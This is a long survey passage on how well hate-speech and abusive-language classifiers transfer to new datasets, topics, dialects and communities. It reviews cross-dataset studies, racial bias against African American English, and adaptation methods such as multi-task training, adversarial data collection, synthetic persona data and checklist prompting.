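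Unlike other differences between communities, a difference in what counts as abuse changes the correct label for a post. If two communities would label 10% of the chess forum's posts differently, a classifier that follows the first community's rules perfectly will mislabel 10% of them under the second's. No representation of the post can fix this, because the post doesn't contain the rules. The developer has to supply them, as labels or as a written policy.

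In symbols, the probability of a post x with label y is

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

New words and topics change p(x), the mix of posts, while a new norm changes p(y | x), the label a given post should get. Both can change over time. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing a Lexicon of Abusive Words*, mention "remoaner", a blend of "moan" and "remainer" for people who complained about the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. A classifier from 2015 could not have learned it as a word, although "moan" might help a classifier that uses pieces of words. Nobata and colleagues measured this kind of ageing within a single site, using a year of Yahoo comments.

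### Word counts on nine datasets

In *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*, Karan and Šnajder (2018) ran one of the first broad tests of how abuse classifiers perform on new datasets. They merged every kind of abuse in nine English datasets into one class. They then trained a very simple classifier, a linear support vector machine using single-word counts, on each dataset and tested it on all nine. F1 often fell by more than half when the test posts came from a different dataset than the training posts.

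| Test posts | Trained on the same dataset | Best result from elsewhere | Flag every post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian newspaper comments | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Fox News comments | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Waseem and Hovy's tweets | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Wikipedia, personal attacks | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Wikipedia, Jigsaw's competition | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

*F1 for the abusive class. "Elsewhere" leaves out other Wikipedia collections for the last two rows. The last column follows from each dataset's share of abuse.*

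The last column makes the results look worse than Karan and Šnajder suggested. Excluding pairs of Wikipedia collections, there are 60 combinations of training and test data from different datasets. In at most ten of them, the classifier beat a program that flags everything. The threshold is probably part of the problem, since a classifier trained on Wikipedia, where about a tenth of the comments are abusive, will flag too few posts in a collection where a third are.

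Karan and Šnajder concluded that a small dataset from the right domain is better than a very large one from another. Their classifier scored 0.49 on Fox News comments when trained on about 1,200 other Fox News comments, but 0.13 when trained on about 160,000 comments from Jigsaw's Wikipedia competition.

They drew no conclusions from the Wikipedia pairs because some of those collections share comments. Two of them contain almost the same texts with different labels, and a third shares 68% of its comments with those two. A researcher who treated these as separate datasets would find excellent transfer, but the result would be weak evidence of how well a model handles new comments.

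### BERT on four sets of tweets

In *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) ran a similar test with BERT on four collections of English tweets, again reducing the labels to abusive or not abusive.

| Training tweets | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | Founta | OffensEval 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | (0.88) | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
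| Davidson | 0.69 | (0.94) | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | (0.93) | 0.74 |
| OffensEval 2019 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | (0.77) |
| *Same label for every tweet, whichever scores higher* | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

*Macro F1. Columns are test sets, and parentheses mark in-dataset tests.*

Yin and Zubiaga summarise these results as drops of 2 to 30 points, but the largest drop is 35, for the model trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and tested on Davidson's. One score rose by 14 points, when the model trained on OffensEval's tweets was tested on Founta's, presumably because Founta's abusive tweets are easier to recognise. The size of a drop therefore depends on the difficulty of the two test sets as well as on how well the model transfers. Comparing each score with that of the model trained on the target dataset avoids this problem and gives losses of 2 to 41 points.

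BERT always had a higher macro F1 than the best program that gives every tweet the same label, but its accuracy was not always higher. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, labelling everything clean is right 74% of the time, while the BERT models trained on Founta's and OffensEval's tweets were right 73% and 71% of the time.

How well a model works on a new dataset depends heavily on what its training data covers. When Swamy and colleagues ran a model trained on OffensEval on all of Founta's tweets, it flagged 97% of the abusive ones and only 9% of the normal ones. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, it flagged 43% of the sexist ones and 20% of the harmless ones. Most of OffensEval's data seemed to be political, and a search of its 14,100 tweets for sexist terms from Hatebase found only 55, so the model had very few examples of sexist abuse to learn from.

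Swamy and colleagues' main conclusion was that models do better on other datasets when their training data contains a larger share of abuse. The evidence comes mostly from Davidson's tweets, 77% of which are abusive, because the other three datasets are all between 26% and 33% abusive. Anything else peculiar to Davidson's dataset could therefore explain the result equally well. For instance, Davidson's and Founta's teams both searched for tweets using words from Hatebase, which may be why BERT did so well on Founta's tweets after training on Davidson's. Wiegand's 2019 study of sampling found instead that the datasets with the least abuse transferred best. Yin and Zubiaga report one explanation for the conflict, that a larger share of abuse in training makes a model catch more abuse but also raise more false alarms. Whether that improves the overall score depends on the test set.

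### Which kind of model transfers best

Swamy and colleagues compared BERT with a support vector machine and two other neural models within each dataset, where BERT led the runner-up by 1 to 3 points. They tested only BERT across datasets, so their results don't show whether it transfers better than the other methods. Their scores also can't be compared directly with Karan and Šnajder's, because Swamy and colleagues used macro F1 and Karan and Šnajder used F1 for the abusive class. A program that flags everything scores much better on the second measure.

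Yin and Zubiaga looked for studies that did compare models across datasets. They found that BERT and its relatives usually transferred best, followed by recurrent networks, with simpler models behind. Each step of that order has exceptions on particular pairs of datasets:

- Logistic regression on n-grams sometimes beat an LSTM in Gröndahl and colleagues' tests.
- A support vector machine sometimes beat both an LSTM and BERT in work by Pamungkas, Basile and Patti.
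- fastText sometimes beat BERT in the 2021 experiment with 1,698 classifiers, by Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner.

Fortuna and her colleagues also found that the share of test words missing from the training vocabulary was among the best predictors of how well a classifier would transfer. This fits the idea that pretraining helps mainly by covering more words. They also found that broad labels such as "toxic" or "offensive" transfer better than "hate speech", which researchers define less consistently. A better model can reduce the problem of missing vocabulary but not the problem of inconsistent definitions.

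The ranking of two models can flip between datasets even when the language, site and type of abuse are the same. In *Misogyny Detection in Twitter*, Pamungkas et al. trained and tested the same model designs on English tweets from two 2018 competitions, IberEval and EVALITA. On IberEval's tweets, a support vector machine with hand-built features had an F1 of 89 and BERT had 84. On EVALITA's, the same kind of support vector machine had 62 and BERT had 68.

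The winning system on IberEval used only six features, including the number of links in a tweet and whether it had a hashtag. Links are probably not much of a clue to misogyny. More likely, the misogynistic tweets came from different sources than the rest and looked different on the surface. If so, the hand-built system was good at detecting differences specific to that collection rather than misogyny.

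Studies also rarely test on the same data. In the dozen studies that Yin and Zubiaga compare, Waseem and Hovy's tweets appear in ten, but no other dataset appears in more than five, and seven of the 17 appear in only one. This matters because the choice of datasets can change the score far more than the choice of model. BERT lost 2 points when trained on Davidson's tweets and tested on Founta's, but 35 when trained on Waseem and Hovy's and tested on Davidson's. If two studies had each used one of these pairs to test a different model, readers would have credited the models with a difference that came from the data. Yin and Zubiaga rightly advise caution about any ranking of models by how well they transfer.

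### A word list that held up

Wiegand and colleagues make the best case for a simple method. Their list of insults did worst on familiar data but best on unfamiliar data. They reasoned that a word like "football" may signal abuse in one collection, but insults signal it nearly everywhere, so a classifier that uses only insults relies less on patterns specific to one collection.

They began with 1,650 negative English words and had five people judge whether each was abusive. A word counted as abusive only if at least four agreed, which left 551. They then trained a support vector machine to recognise such words from clues that don't depend on any collection of abusive posts. One clue was how often a noun appeared on Twitter in the pattern "called me a ___". Another was whether a word expresses the speaker's view, as "ugly" does, or the view of the person described, as "disappointed" does.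 Abusive words are much more often of the first sort. They also used clues from dictionary definitions and word embeddings. They applied the classifier to the negative words in Wiktionary, an online dictionary written by volunteers, and got a list of 2,989 abusive words, ranked by the classifier's confidence.

Finally, they trained a second support vector machine to classify posts using only the ranks of the listed words. They compared it with a recurrent network like the one Pavlopoulos and colleagues used, a support vector machine with Nobata and colleagues' full set of features, and fastText.

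| System | Same dataset | Different dataset | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 70.7 | 67.4 | 3.3 |
| fastText | 79.3 | 58.4 | 20.9 |
| Recurrent network | 77.6 | 57.4 | 20.2 |
| Nobata and colleagues' features | 83.7 | 58.1 | 25.6 |

*F1 in percent, averaged over four datasets. Labelling every post clean would average 43.5.*

The word list beat all three other systems on 10 of the 12 pairs of datasets. The ranking on familiar data barely predicted these results. The system with the best features had beaten the list by 13 points on familiar data, but here it fell 9 points behind the list, to about the level of the other two systems.

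Some word lists work much better than others. Hatebase's 430 words barely beat labelling every post clean, perhaps because they include "pancake" and "Pepsi". The 551 hand-checked words did better than two lists about three times as long. Including adjectives also helped, because people who disguise an insulting noun often leave the adjective before it unchanged, as in "slimy" followed by a noun full of asterisks. Most other lists contain few adjectives.

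The list's advantage is mostly in detecting explicit abuse. When the researchers removed abusive posts that contained no abusive words, the list's average score rose from 64 to 80 on Warner and Hirschberg's paragraphs and from 62 to 73 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. They concluded, reasonably for 2018, that only explicit abuse can be detected reliably in a new domain. However, they tested no pretrained models, and one such model, NV-Embed, has since transferred well between datasets of implicit abuse.

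The word list also drew on more than 8,000 human judgments about words, which the others lacked. With Wulczyn's 115,643 Wikipedia comments as training data, Nobata and colleagues' features matched the list on one of the three other datasets, where both scored 75. Large, varied training data can sometimes make up for the lack of a good lexicon.

### Changing only the topic

These tests all change the topic, search terms, annotators and definition at once. Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz, in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022), changed only the topic. They collected 100,000 tweets each in English and Turkish, with 20,000 per language on each of five topics (religion, gender, race, politics and sports). The same pool of 20 annotators used the same guidelines to label all the tweets as hateful, offensive or normal.

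They trained BERT (or BERTurk, for Turkish) on one topic and tested it on another. Their measure was

recovery(S, T) = M(S, T) / M(T, T)

where M(S, T) is the weighted F1 of a model trained on topic S and tested on topic T. A model trained on English tweets about religion scored 92% as well on tweets about gender as a model trained on gender did. Average recovery was 96% in English and 92% in Turkish.

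These figures are flattering, because about two-thirds of the English tweets are normal and weighted F1 gives normal tweets most of the weight. A program that labelled every English tweet normal would "recover" between 58% and 75%, depending on the topic. If that program's score counts as zero, average recovery in English is closer to 89%. It is still high. Changing the topic by itself cost BERT far less than changing datasets cost it in most of Swamy and colleagues' tests, which suggests that much of the usual loss comes from how teams search for posts and label them. (The two experiments used different measures, so the comparison is only a rough one.)

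In English, gender was the hardest topic to handle without its own training data, with an average recovery of 91%. In Turkish, politics was slightly harder, at 90% compared with 91% for gender. Toraman and colleagues' English figures don't really support their claim that sports fails to transfer to other topics. The sports model's average recovery on other English topics was 94%, about the same as the politics model's. The researchers judged transfer by how far a model's score fell from its score on its own topic, and the sports model had the highest score to fall from. In Turkish, the sports model was the weakest, at 88%, and the researchers' guess that sports fans have their own slang may be right there.

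On this measure, some models also seem to lose little performance when tested on another research team's data. A BERT model trained on HateXplain, which used different annotators and took some of its posts from another site, scored 0.769 on the English tweets without further training, compared with 0.816 for BERT trained on 90,000 of those tweets.

### False alarms on African American English

A classifier can work poorly for a community even when its training data includes that community's posts. Many African Americans on Twitter write in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, in which a reclaimed slur can be a friendly form of address. Swamy and colleagues report that other researchers found 2,161 tweets in this dialect in Davidson's dataset that annotators had marked as offensive or hateful for containing one such word, although the writers used it to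 signal informality and belonging. These tweets make up nearly 9% of the dataset.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) measured the consequences in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They used a program that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English. A classifier trained on Davidson's tweets flagged about 46% of the inoffensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. A classifier trained on Founta's tweets flagged 26% of the non-abusive tweets in the dialect as abusive, compared with about 5% of those in white-aligned English.

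The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber published *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and ran them on large samples of tweets in the two varieties of English. The classifiers from all five datasets flagged African American English at substantially higher rates. Nobody had labelled the sampled tweets, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the extra flags were wrong, but Sap and colleagues' figures suggest that many were.

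The error starts in the labels, when annotators who don't know the dialect mistake a friendly word for a slur. The classifier then learns to associate abuse with that word and with the ordinary dialect words around it, which is how Wang's network came to treat "boutta" as a sign of hate speech. Testing on the same dataset hides the problem because the test labels contain the same mistakes. Sap and colleagues' 46% is therefore likely an underestimate, since it counts only tweets that the annotators had labeled inoffensive.

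Pretraining can teach a model what the dialect's words mean, but fine-tuning on these labels still rewards it for flagging those words. Telling annotators about the dialect might help. When Sap and colleagues told annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English, they were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

Newer results are encouraging but inconclusive. The language models that passed nearly all of HateCheck in 2026 were not fine-tuned on these tweets, so they did not learn directly from the tweets' labels. But HateCheck's short template sentences are a poor sample of how people write in any dialect, and only one of its 29 tests covers reclaimed slurs. A site therefore can't use a good HateCheck score to estimate how often a model will mistakenly flag its African American users.

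### From general hate to misogyny in Polish

Gajewska (2026), in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, tested whether models that recognise harmful language in general can recognise misogyny on a different platform. The general data came from BAN-PL, a collection of comments from the Polish site Wykop in which the harmful comments are ones that professional moderators had removed from the site. The new data were 867 Facebook comments about a controversy involving a well-known Polish woman. Just over half were neutral, and most of the rest were misogynistic.

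Gajewska trained two ordinary pretrained models, a Polish BERT and HerBERT, on 800 comments from BAN-PL. Two others, HerBERT-Guard and Bielik-Guard, had already been trained on broader safety data, and Gajewska used them without further training.

| Model and training data | F1 on BAN-PL | F1 on new comments | Harmful comments flagged | Neutral comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, BAN-PL | 0.88 | 0.57 | 43% | 27% |
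| HerBERT, BAN-PL | 0.83 | 0.51 | 72% | 66% |
| HerBERT-Guard, safety data | 0.75 | 0.69 | 50% | 11% |
| Bielik-Guard, safety data | 0.88 | 0.63 | 41% | 12% |
| BERT, new comments | – | 0.75 | 77% | 26% |
| HerBERT, new comments | – | 0.76 | 65% | 13% |

*Macro F1. The last two columns are estimates from the reported scores, assuming that the test comments had the same mix as the whole collection.*

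BERT and HerBERT were trained on the same comments, and each lost more than 30 points on the new collection. BERT missed most of the misogyny, while HerBERT flagged two-thirds of the neutral comments and barely distinguished them from the harmful ones. Training on several hundred comments from the new collection brought both models back to about 0.75, so the comments were not simply too hard to classify.

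Gajewska concludes that safety training transfers better. That holds for HerBERT-Guard, which lost only 6 points, but Bielik-Guard lost 24. Both models' advantage was mainly in correctly classifying neutral comments, and neither caught more than about half of the harmful ones. With 174 test comments, the standard error of each accuracy is nearly 4 percentage points, so Bielik-Guard's lead over BERT may be due to chance. The reported training, validation and test sets total 1,041 comments, but the collection has only 867. Some comments may have been used twice, which could have inflated the scores in the last two rows.

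The study also had two commercial large language models, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3, label all the comments from written guidelines, and an expert settled their disagreements. On a random 100 comments that the expert labelled independently, GPT-5.5 agreed with the expert on 79 (a kappa of 0.60) and Grok on 73. These models needed no Polish training examples, yet they did about as well as the small models trained on this same controversy. The smaller Polish language models did far worse when prompted, with accuracies of 52% for PLLuM and 43% for Bielik-7B in classifying comments as misogyny, stereotyping or neutral.

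Gajewska also says that HerBERT-Guard, which reached 78% after training on the three labels, outperformed GPT and Grok. The comparison isn't sound because HerBERT-Guard's score measures agreement with labels that came largely from GPT and Grok, while the scores for GPT and Grok measure agreement with the expert, on different comments.

The problem of norms also affects prompted models. In Paschalides and colleagues' comparisons, giving a model the dataset's own definition hurt about as often as it helped.

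### A random day on Twitter

Every dataset so far either has a far higher proportion of abuse than the site it came from, or comes from places where the researchers expected to find abuse. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *HateDay* to avoid this by sampling at random from all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022. It covers eight languages, with separate English samples from four countries.

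Public detection models did much worse on these tweets than on the usual academic datasets, with very low performance overall and the lowest for languages from outside Europe. Part of the reason is that hate is rare, which lowers precision, as in the formula above. The researchers also found that the models confused offensive tweets with hateful ones, and that academic datasets focus on different targets from those people attack most on an ordinary day. They thought human review of the flagged tweets would not make such a system practical, because finding most of the hate would mean paying reviewers to read too many harmless tweets.

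This is stronger evidence about real use than any of the cross-dataset tables, but it covers only one site on one day, and models publicly available in 2024. The mix of targets would be different on a day with an election or a terrorist attack.

### A test of communities instead of datasets

A drop in a model's performance from one dataset to another is weak evidence about how it would perform in a new community. Swamy and colleagues' four datasets differ in search terms and labellers, but all came from Twitter. Some datasets also share posts. According to Pamungkas et al., most of HatEval's tweets about women came from the IberEval and EVALITA competitions, so a model trained on data from one of those competitions and tested on HatEval might be tested on tweets it has already seen. Gajewska's Facebook comments are closer to a real community, but they are all about one woman and one controversy.

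Posts shared between datasets make transfer look too easy, but conflicting labels make it look harder than it would be on a real site, which would give the developer its rules.

A fairer test would use communities that differ in known ways, such as a chess forum, a regional news site and a group where most people write in African American English. Researchers would take a random sample of each community's posts from a fixed month. Members would label the posts by their community's own rules, and outsiders would label the same posts by one common definition of abuse. Comparing the two sets of labels would help separate classifier failures caused by a community's rules from those caused by its vocabulary or topics. A second sample six months later would show the effect of time.

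Random sampling is expensive when abuse is rare, but the researchers need not label everything. Suppose that a classifier flags 1,000 of a forum's 100,000 posts and members judge 400 of those abusive. They then label a random 5,000 of the 99,000 posts that it passed and find 30 abusive ones. The estimated number of misses is

99,000 × 30 / 5,000 = 594

so recall is 400 / (400 + 594), or about 40%, with a standard error of 4 or 5 percentage points. This takes 6,000 labels per community instead of 100,000. Several classifiers can share the random sample, though each will need labels for its own flags. The share of clean posts flagged should have a separate figure for each dialect, since a low average can hide a group that the classifier flags constantly.

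The site would have to cooperate, because its moderators delete the worst posts, often within hours. A sample of what is still online would leave out much of the abuse the classifier is supposed to find.

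## Ways of adapting a classifier to a new community

Labelling several thousand of the chess forum's posts would help a classifier learn the forum's words, targets and rules. Few forums can afford this, so researchers have looked for substitutes, most of which help more with words and targets than with rules.

### Further pretraining on abusive text

Unlabelled text is the easiest material to collect. A developer can continue BERT's pretraining on posts like those it will classify. If a chess forum has many sentences like "You patzer, that was mate in one", the model learns to predict "patzer" where it would have predicted "idiot" before. The developer then fine-tunes the model on labelled posts as usual.

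In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) trained BERT further on comments from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) reports that these comments totalled 43 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The resulting model, HateBERT, beat ordinary BERT on all three datasets: OffensEval 2019, HatEval, and AbusEval, which relabels OffensEval's tweets.

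When Caselli and colleagues moved the fine-tuned models between datasets, the results suggested that transfer depends on whether the datasets' labels are compatible. This makes sense because the extra text from banned communities teaches a model about words but not about what a site forbids. That text also probably mentions minority groups mostly in hostile sentences, which could make a model more likely to flag a post just for naming a group. A forum with enough posts of its own could use those instead.

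### Sharing a network between datasets

Merging two labelled datasets is risky when the teams followed different rules, because the classifier may receive opposite labels for similar posts. Multi-task training keeps the rules apart. The datasets share most of the network, but each has its own output layer, and training reduces

L = Σₖ λₖ Lₖ(θ, φₖ)

where θ stands for the shared weights, φₖ for the output weights of dataset k, Lₖ for the loss on that dataset and λₖ for its importance. Political tweets can help θ represent insults, while the chess forum's output layer learns that "I'm going to crush you" is acceptable. This deals with conflicting rules directly, but the forum must label enough posts to train its own layer.

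Zeerak Waseem, James Thorne and Joachim Bingel applied multi-task training to hate speech in 2018. Their networks were small and used character n-grams or subword embeddings. Yin and Zubiaga list this work among a handful of attempts to improve transfer when most researchers were only measuring how poorly classifiers transferred. *Transfer Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2019) also shares feature weights between classifiers for two datasets with different labels, which should help most when labelled posts are scarce.

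Karan and Šnajder tried a simpler form of domain adaptation that works with word counts. It gives every feature a shared copy, a copy for the outside dataset and a copy for the target dataset. If x is a post's list of word counts, an outside post becomes (x, x, 0) and a target post becomes (x, 0, x). The classifier can then give "idiot" a high weight in the shared copy and "crush" a high weight only in the political copy. In most cases this method worked better than training on the target dataset alone, especially when a large dataset supplemented a small one.

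Shared training can also include tasks other than detecting abuse. *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* (2022) reports that training a hate speech detector on sentiment analysis and name recognition in two languages helped it transfer from one language to the other without hate speech labels in the second.

The main objection to multi-task training is negative transfer, in which misleading information from one task lowers performance on another. *Mitigating Negative Transfer with Task Awareness* (Magnossão de Paula, Rosso and Spina, 2023) reduced the problem by giving the network information about which task it is working on. This approach beat ordinary multi-task training at detecting sexism, hate speech and toxic language, but it still requires labels from the new community.

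### Comparing a post with other communities

A new site can also use data from other communities whose typical behavior is already known. Bag of Communities, which Eshwar Chandrasekharan, Eric Gilbert and colleagues published in 2017, measures how closely a post resembles the language of nine communities on 4chan, Reddit, Voat and MetaFilter, and a classifier uses these similarities as features. A comment that resembles posts on 4chan more than posts on the carefully moderated MetaFilter is more likely to be abusive.

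According to Georgia Tech's announcement (2017), Bag of Communities was developed because methods that rely on a site's own data often can't get enough of it, and many sites simply close their comments. Bag of Communities was about 75% accurate on a large site that had supplied no training examples. Training on 100,000 posts judged by the site's moderators raised its accuracy to about 91%, but few small forums have that many judged posts.

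The method helps with unfamiliar words if one of the nine communities uses them. But similarity depends on both topic and tone, so a friendly post about video games could resemble posts from a hostile gaming board. A community without labeled data can influence the result only by choosing which communities to compare itself with.

### Posts written to fool the classifier

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, paid people to find a classifier's weaknesses. They first trained RoBERTa on 468,928 posts from 11 existing datasets. Trained annotators then wrote new posts, saw at once whether the model had misclassified them, and tried again. Other annotators checked the labels, and the researchers trained a new model on the results. Four rounds produced the 41,255 posts now known as DynaHate, 54% of them hateful.

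From the second round on, half of the posts were small edits that reversed the original post's label, such as replacing the name of a minority group with "the local council". A model can't classify both versions correctly by relying on the words they share. These edits help most with misleading keywords, such as the names of groups.

Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95%, probably in part because the training posts were similar to the test posts. In the second round, annotators worked from a list of 22 known difficulties, including negation and quoted hate, which HateCheck also tests. The researchers counted each training post from that round 100 times, so these posts made up roughly 60% of the training data for the later models.

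The annotators' habits were also a problem. Some reused the same template for one group after another, a practice the researchers then banned. The model performed substantially worse on posts by people whose writing it had not seen, so the researchers took about half of every test set from such people. Agreement on labels fell from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 in the third, when annotators based their posts on real online hate.

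A community could use this method to teach a classifier its own rule, since the annotators follow written guidelines. But Vidgen and colleagues needed 20 trained people, expert reviewers and measures to protect the annotators' welfare. According to Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, HateDay used a random sample of tweets to show that models trained on such data still struggle with an unfamiliar mix of posts.

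### Separating insults from their usual targets

In ordinary data, "are parasites" is more likely to follow a mention of immigrants than of women, so a classifier may fail to recognise the insult when it has a different target. Calabrese and colleagues built a training set to encourage compositional generalisation, the ability to recognise familiar parts in new combinations.

They started with PLEAD, a dataset in which annotators had marked the role of each phrase, such as target, threat or dehumanising comparison. A set of grammar rules then combined the phrases so that every target t appeared with every hostile expression e equally often. Knowing the target therefore gives no information about the expression:

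P(e | t) = P(e)

Language models turned the combinations into 364,261 posts, including some implausible ones. The test posts contained new combinations and new phrases, including names of groups missing from the training data, such as Mongolians and veterans.

Replacing three-quarters of PLEAD's training posts with synthetic ones raised F1 on this test from about 46–47% to 49–50%. F1 for marking hostile phrases rose much more, from 23% to 45%. The models got better at finding these phrases but only slightly better at deciding what the whole post meant. Those that marked phrases even did worse on posts in which the writer rejects the hateful remark, because finding more phrases gave them more chances to wrongly flag a post.

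On PLEAD's own test posts, the phrase-marking models lost less than 2% of their performance, while models that classified the whole post lost 12%. The new test is also entirely synthetic, and an expert who checked 800 of its posts found only 76% of the labels correct, so it is weak evidence about any real community. A practical advantage of marking phrases is that fixed rules turn them into a decision, so a site could in principle add pregnancy to its protected characteristics by changing a rule.

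### Training posts from invented people

Language models can write the whole training set, but direct requests for insults produce repetitive text. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, asked the models to write as particular people. GPT-4o read hostile posts from 4chan and described the person who might have written each one. Removing near-duplicates left 257,473 such personas, to which the researchers added 200,000 from a general collection. A program then chose a varied sample from each source by repeatedly adding the persona least like those already selected:

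next persona = argmaxᵢ minⱼ (1 − eᵢ·eⱼ)

where eᵢ is the embedding of an unselected persona and eⱼ that of a selected one. This produced 2,285 personas. Eight language models wrote short monologues giving each persona's positive or negative views of 34 groups. Six automatic judges labelled the 791,283 usable texts, and a text counted as hateful if at least four judges agreed. The final training set has 67,452 texts, half of them hateful.

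| Model | Training | HateXplain | Davidson | Measuring Hate Speech | HateBenchSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | prompted | 79.3 | 80.4 | 70.1 | 89.2 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | PersonaHate | 71.3 | 78.8 | 70.9 | 88.9 |
| Vidgen and colleagues' model | original | 72.4 | 82.3 | 66.7 | 79.4 |
| Vidgen and colleagues' model | plus PersonaHate | 69.2 | 81.3 | 70.8 | 87.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | prompted | 69.3 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 78.3 |
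| Llama-3.1-8B | PersonaHate | 77.1 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 85.8 |

*F1 in percent. People wrote the posts in the first three datasets; language models wrote those in HateBenchSet.*

DeBERTa-v3, a relative of BERT, did fairly well without training on any human-labelled hate speech. Vidgen and colleagues' model gained 8 points on HateBenchSet, whose machine-written texts concern the same 34 groups, but its average gain across the other three datasets was zero. PersonaHate seems able to replace a general human-written dataset, but there is less evidence that it adds much to one.

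The tests on human-written posts were also easier than usual, because the researchers removed posts labeled "offensive" and kept only clearly hateful and harmless ones. A classifier that flagged every remaining HateXplain post would score about 60%. The researchers had also used HateXplain to choose the four-vote rule, so that dataset wasn't completely new to the system.

A second experiment comes closer to what a developer with a new community would do. The researchers chose six topics, including masks, vaccines and the war in Ukraine, and generated 540 labelled texts about them. Training on these texts raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1 on human-written posts about the topics from 61.0% to 76.7%, ahead of GPT-4o-mini's 69.8%. However, the topics were several years old and had probably appeared in the generators' pretraining data, whereas a dispute that started on a forum last week would not have.

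Generating the full collection took about $120 in fees and 40 hours of processor time, excluding judging fees. The most serious objection is that a generator may repeat stereotypes it has learned and omit insults that only local people would recognise. Human raters flagged 3.2% of the personas as stereotypical, but they judged the descriptions of the speakers, not what the speakers said about the 34 groups. Refusals add another bias, as Llama produced eight times as many usable texts as Claude.

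### A checklist instead of one question

Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, avoid asking a language model whether a post is hateful. They ask ten narrower questions, each in a separate prompt with a short explanation and examples:

1. Does the post target someone for a protected characteristic?
2. Is it derogatory because of that characteristic?
3. Does it contain slurs, epithets or negative stereotypes about a group?
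4. Does it dehumanise a group or portray it as a threat?
5. Does it blame a group for society's problems?
6. Does it call for exclusion or unequal rights?
7. Does it threaten or wish harm?
8. Does it call on others to commit violence?
9. Is the writer serious, rather than quoting, reporting or joking?
10. Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked for their identity?

Each of the ten answers becomes a zero or a one, and a decision tree trained on labelled posts uses them to make a prediction. One of the article's examples is "Ugh, gamers are such basement-dwelling losers." The answer to question 1 is no, because playing games is not a protected characteristic. The answers to questions 7 and 8 are also no, and the answer to question 9 is presumably yes, since the writer means it. The answer to question 3 could be yes or no, because "losers" is an ordinary insult but "basement-dwelling"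 is a stereotype about gamers.

That answer matters because one tree in the article starts with question 3. If the answer to question 3 is yes, the tree goes on to questions 9, 7 and 4 without checking whether gamers are a protected group. The trees rarely used question 1, probably because the posts that dehumanised or threatened people in the training data usually targeted protected groups. On a forum where people mostly insult gamers, ignoring question 1 could cause false alarms, but a moderator could at least see why they happened.

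Explicit questions put to a language model are features chosen by people, like the 47 rules in Spertus's Smokey. Those rules had to match particular wording, whereas the questions can be about meaning.

Using the checklist instead of a direct question raised the AUC of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 0.63 to 0.80 on HateXplain and from 0.88 to 0.96 on HateCheck. The comparison gave the checklist an advantage, because the checklist method also used worked examples and a tree trained on other datasets.

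Fine-tuning the same models is a tougher comparison. Girón and colleagues trained eight models on each of three datasets and tested them on the others. The checklist had the higher average AUC in only eight of the 24 cases. Their claim that it is more robust rests largely on relative AUC:

relative AUC = AUC on another dataset / AUC on the training dataset's own test posts

This ratio can be high because a model scores poorly on the dataset it was trained on. When a 1-billion-weight Llama was trained on Measuring Hate Speech, the checklist had a relative AUC of 108%, compared with 99% for fine-tuning, but its actual AUC on other datasets was 0.68, compared with 0.85 for fine-tuning. A DeBERTa model that scored far worse than guessing on every dataset had a relative AUC of 194%.

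The researchers also argue that the checklist is robust to bad labels. One of their examples is a post that uses a reclaimed slur and grammar typical of African American English. Annotators labelled it harmless, but the checklist flagged it, and the article calls the label a clear mistake. The post is insulting, but the checklist repeated an old error by treating the reclaimed word as a racial slur.

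Answering ten questions about a post takes 0.2 to 2.7 seconds on one graphics processor, depending on the model, but adapting to new labels only requires refitting the tree, which is almost instant. A site could also add a question about a local rule, such as whether a post accuses a player of cheating without evidence. Without such a question, two posts with the same ten answers get the same prediction, even if the community regards them differently.

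### One model for many definitions

Instruction tuning trains a language model on many tasks, each with its own instruction, to make it more flexible. Edman and colleagues trained their combined model, HIPPO, on posts from 36 datasets without merging the labels into one definition. To test this approach on unfamiliar tasks, they trained nine more versions, each without one of the nine test datasets.

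The base model averaged 50.4 on the 17 tasks with prompting alone, 56.4 after training on the other datasets, and 70.3 when training included the test task's own dataset. Training on datasets with other definitions therefore gave less than a third of the improvement achieved when the task's own labels were included. On the five tasks that only require deciding whether a post is abusive, the averages were 67.4, 73.2 and 78.2, so the other datasets gave just over half of the improvement.

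Even that gain may come partly from posts that appear in more than one dataset. The largest improvement on these five tasks, nearly 19 points, was on misogynistic tweets from EVALITA 2018. The training data still included HatEval, which had reused tweets from that competition.

Performance fell on six tasks. Three of them involve deciding whether abuse has a particular target. The teams seem to have interpreted this differently, since about half of HatEval's posts in this task count as targeted, compared with 85% or more in the other two datasets. This looks like negative transfer on a larger scale. Full training on English posts also hurt classification in other languages.

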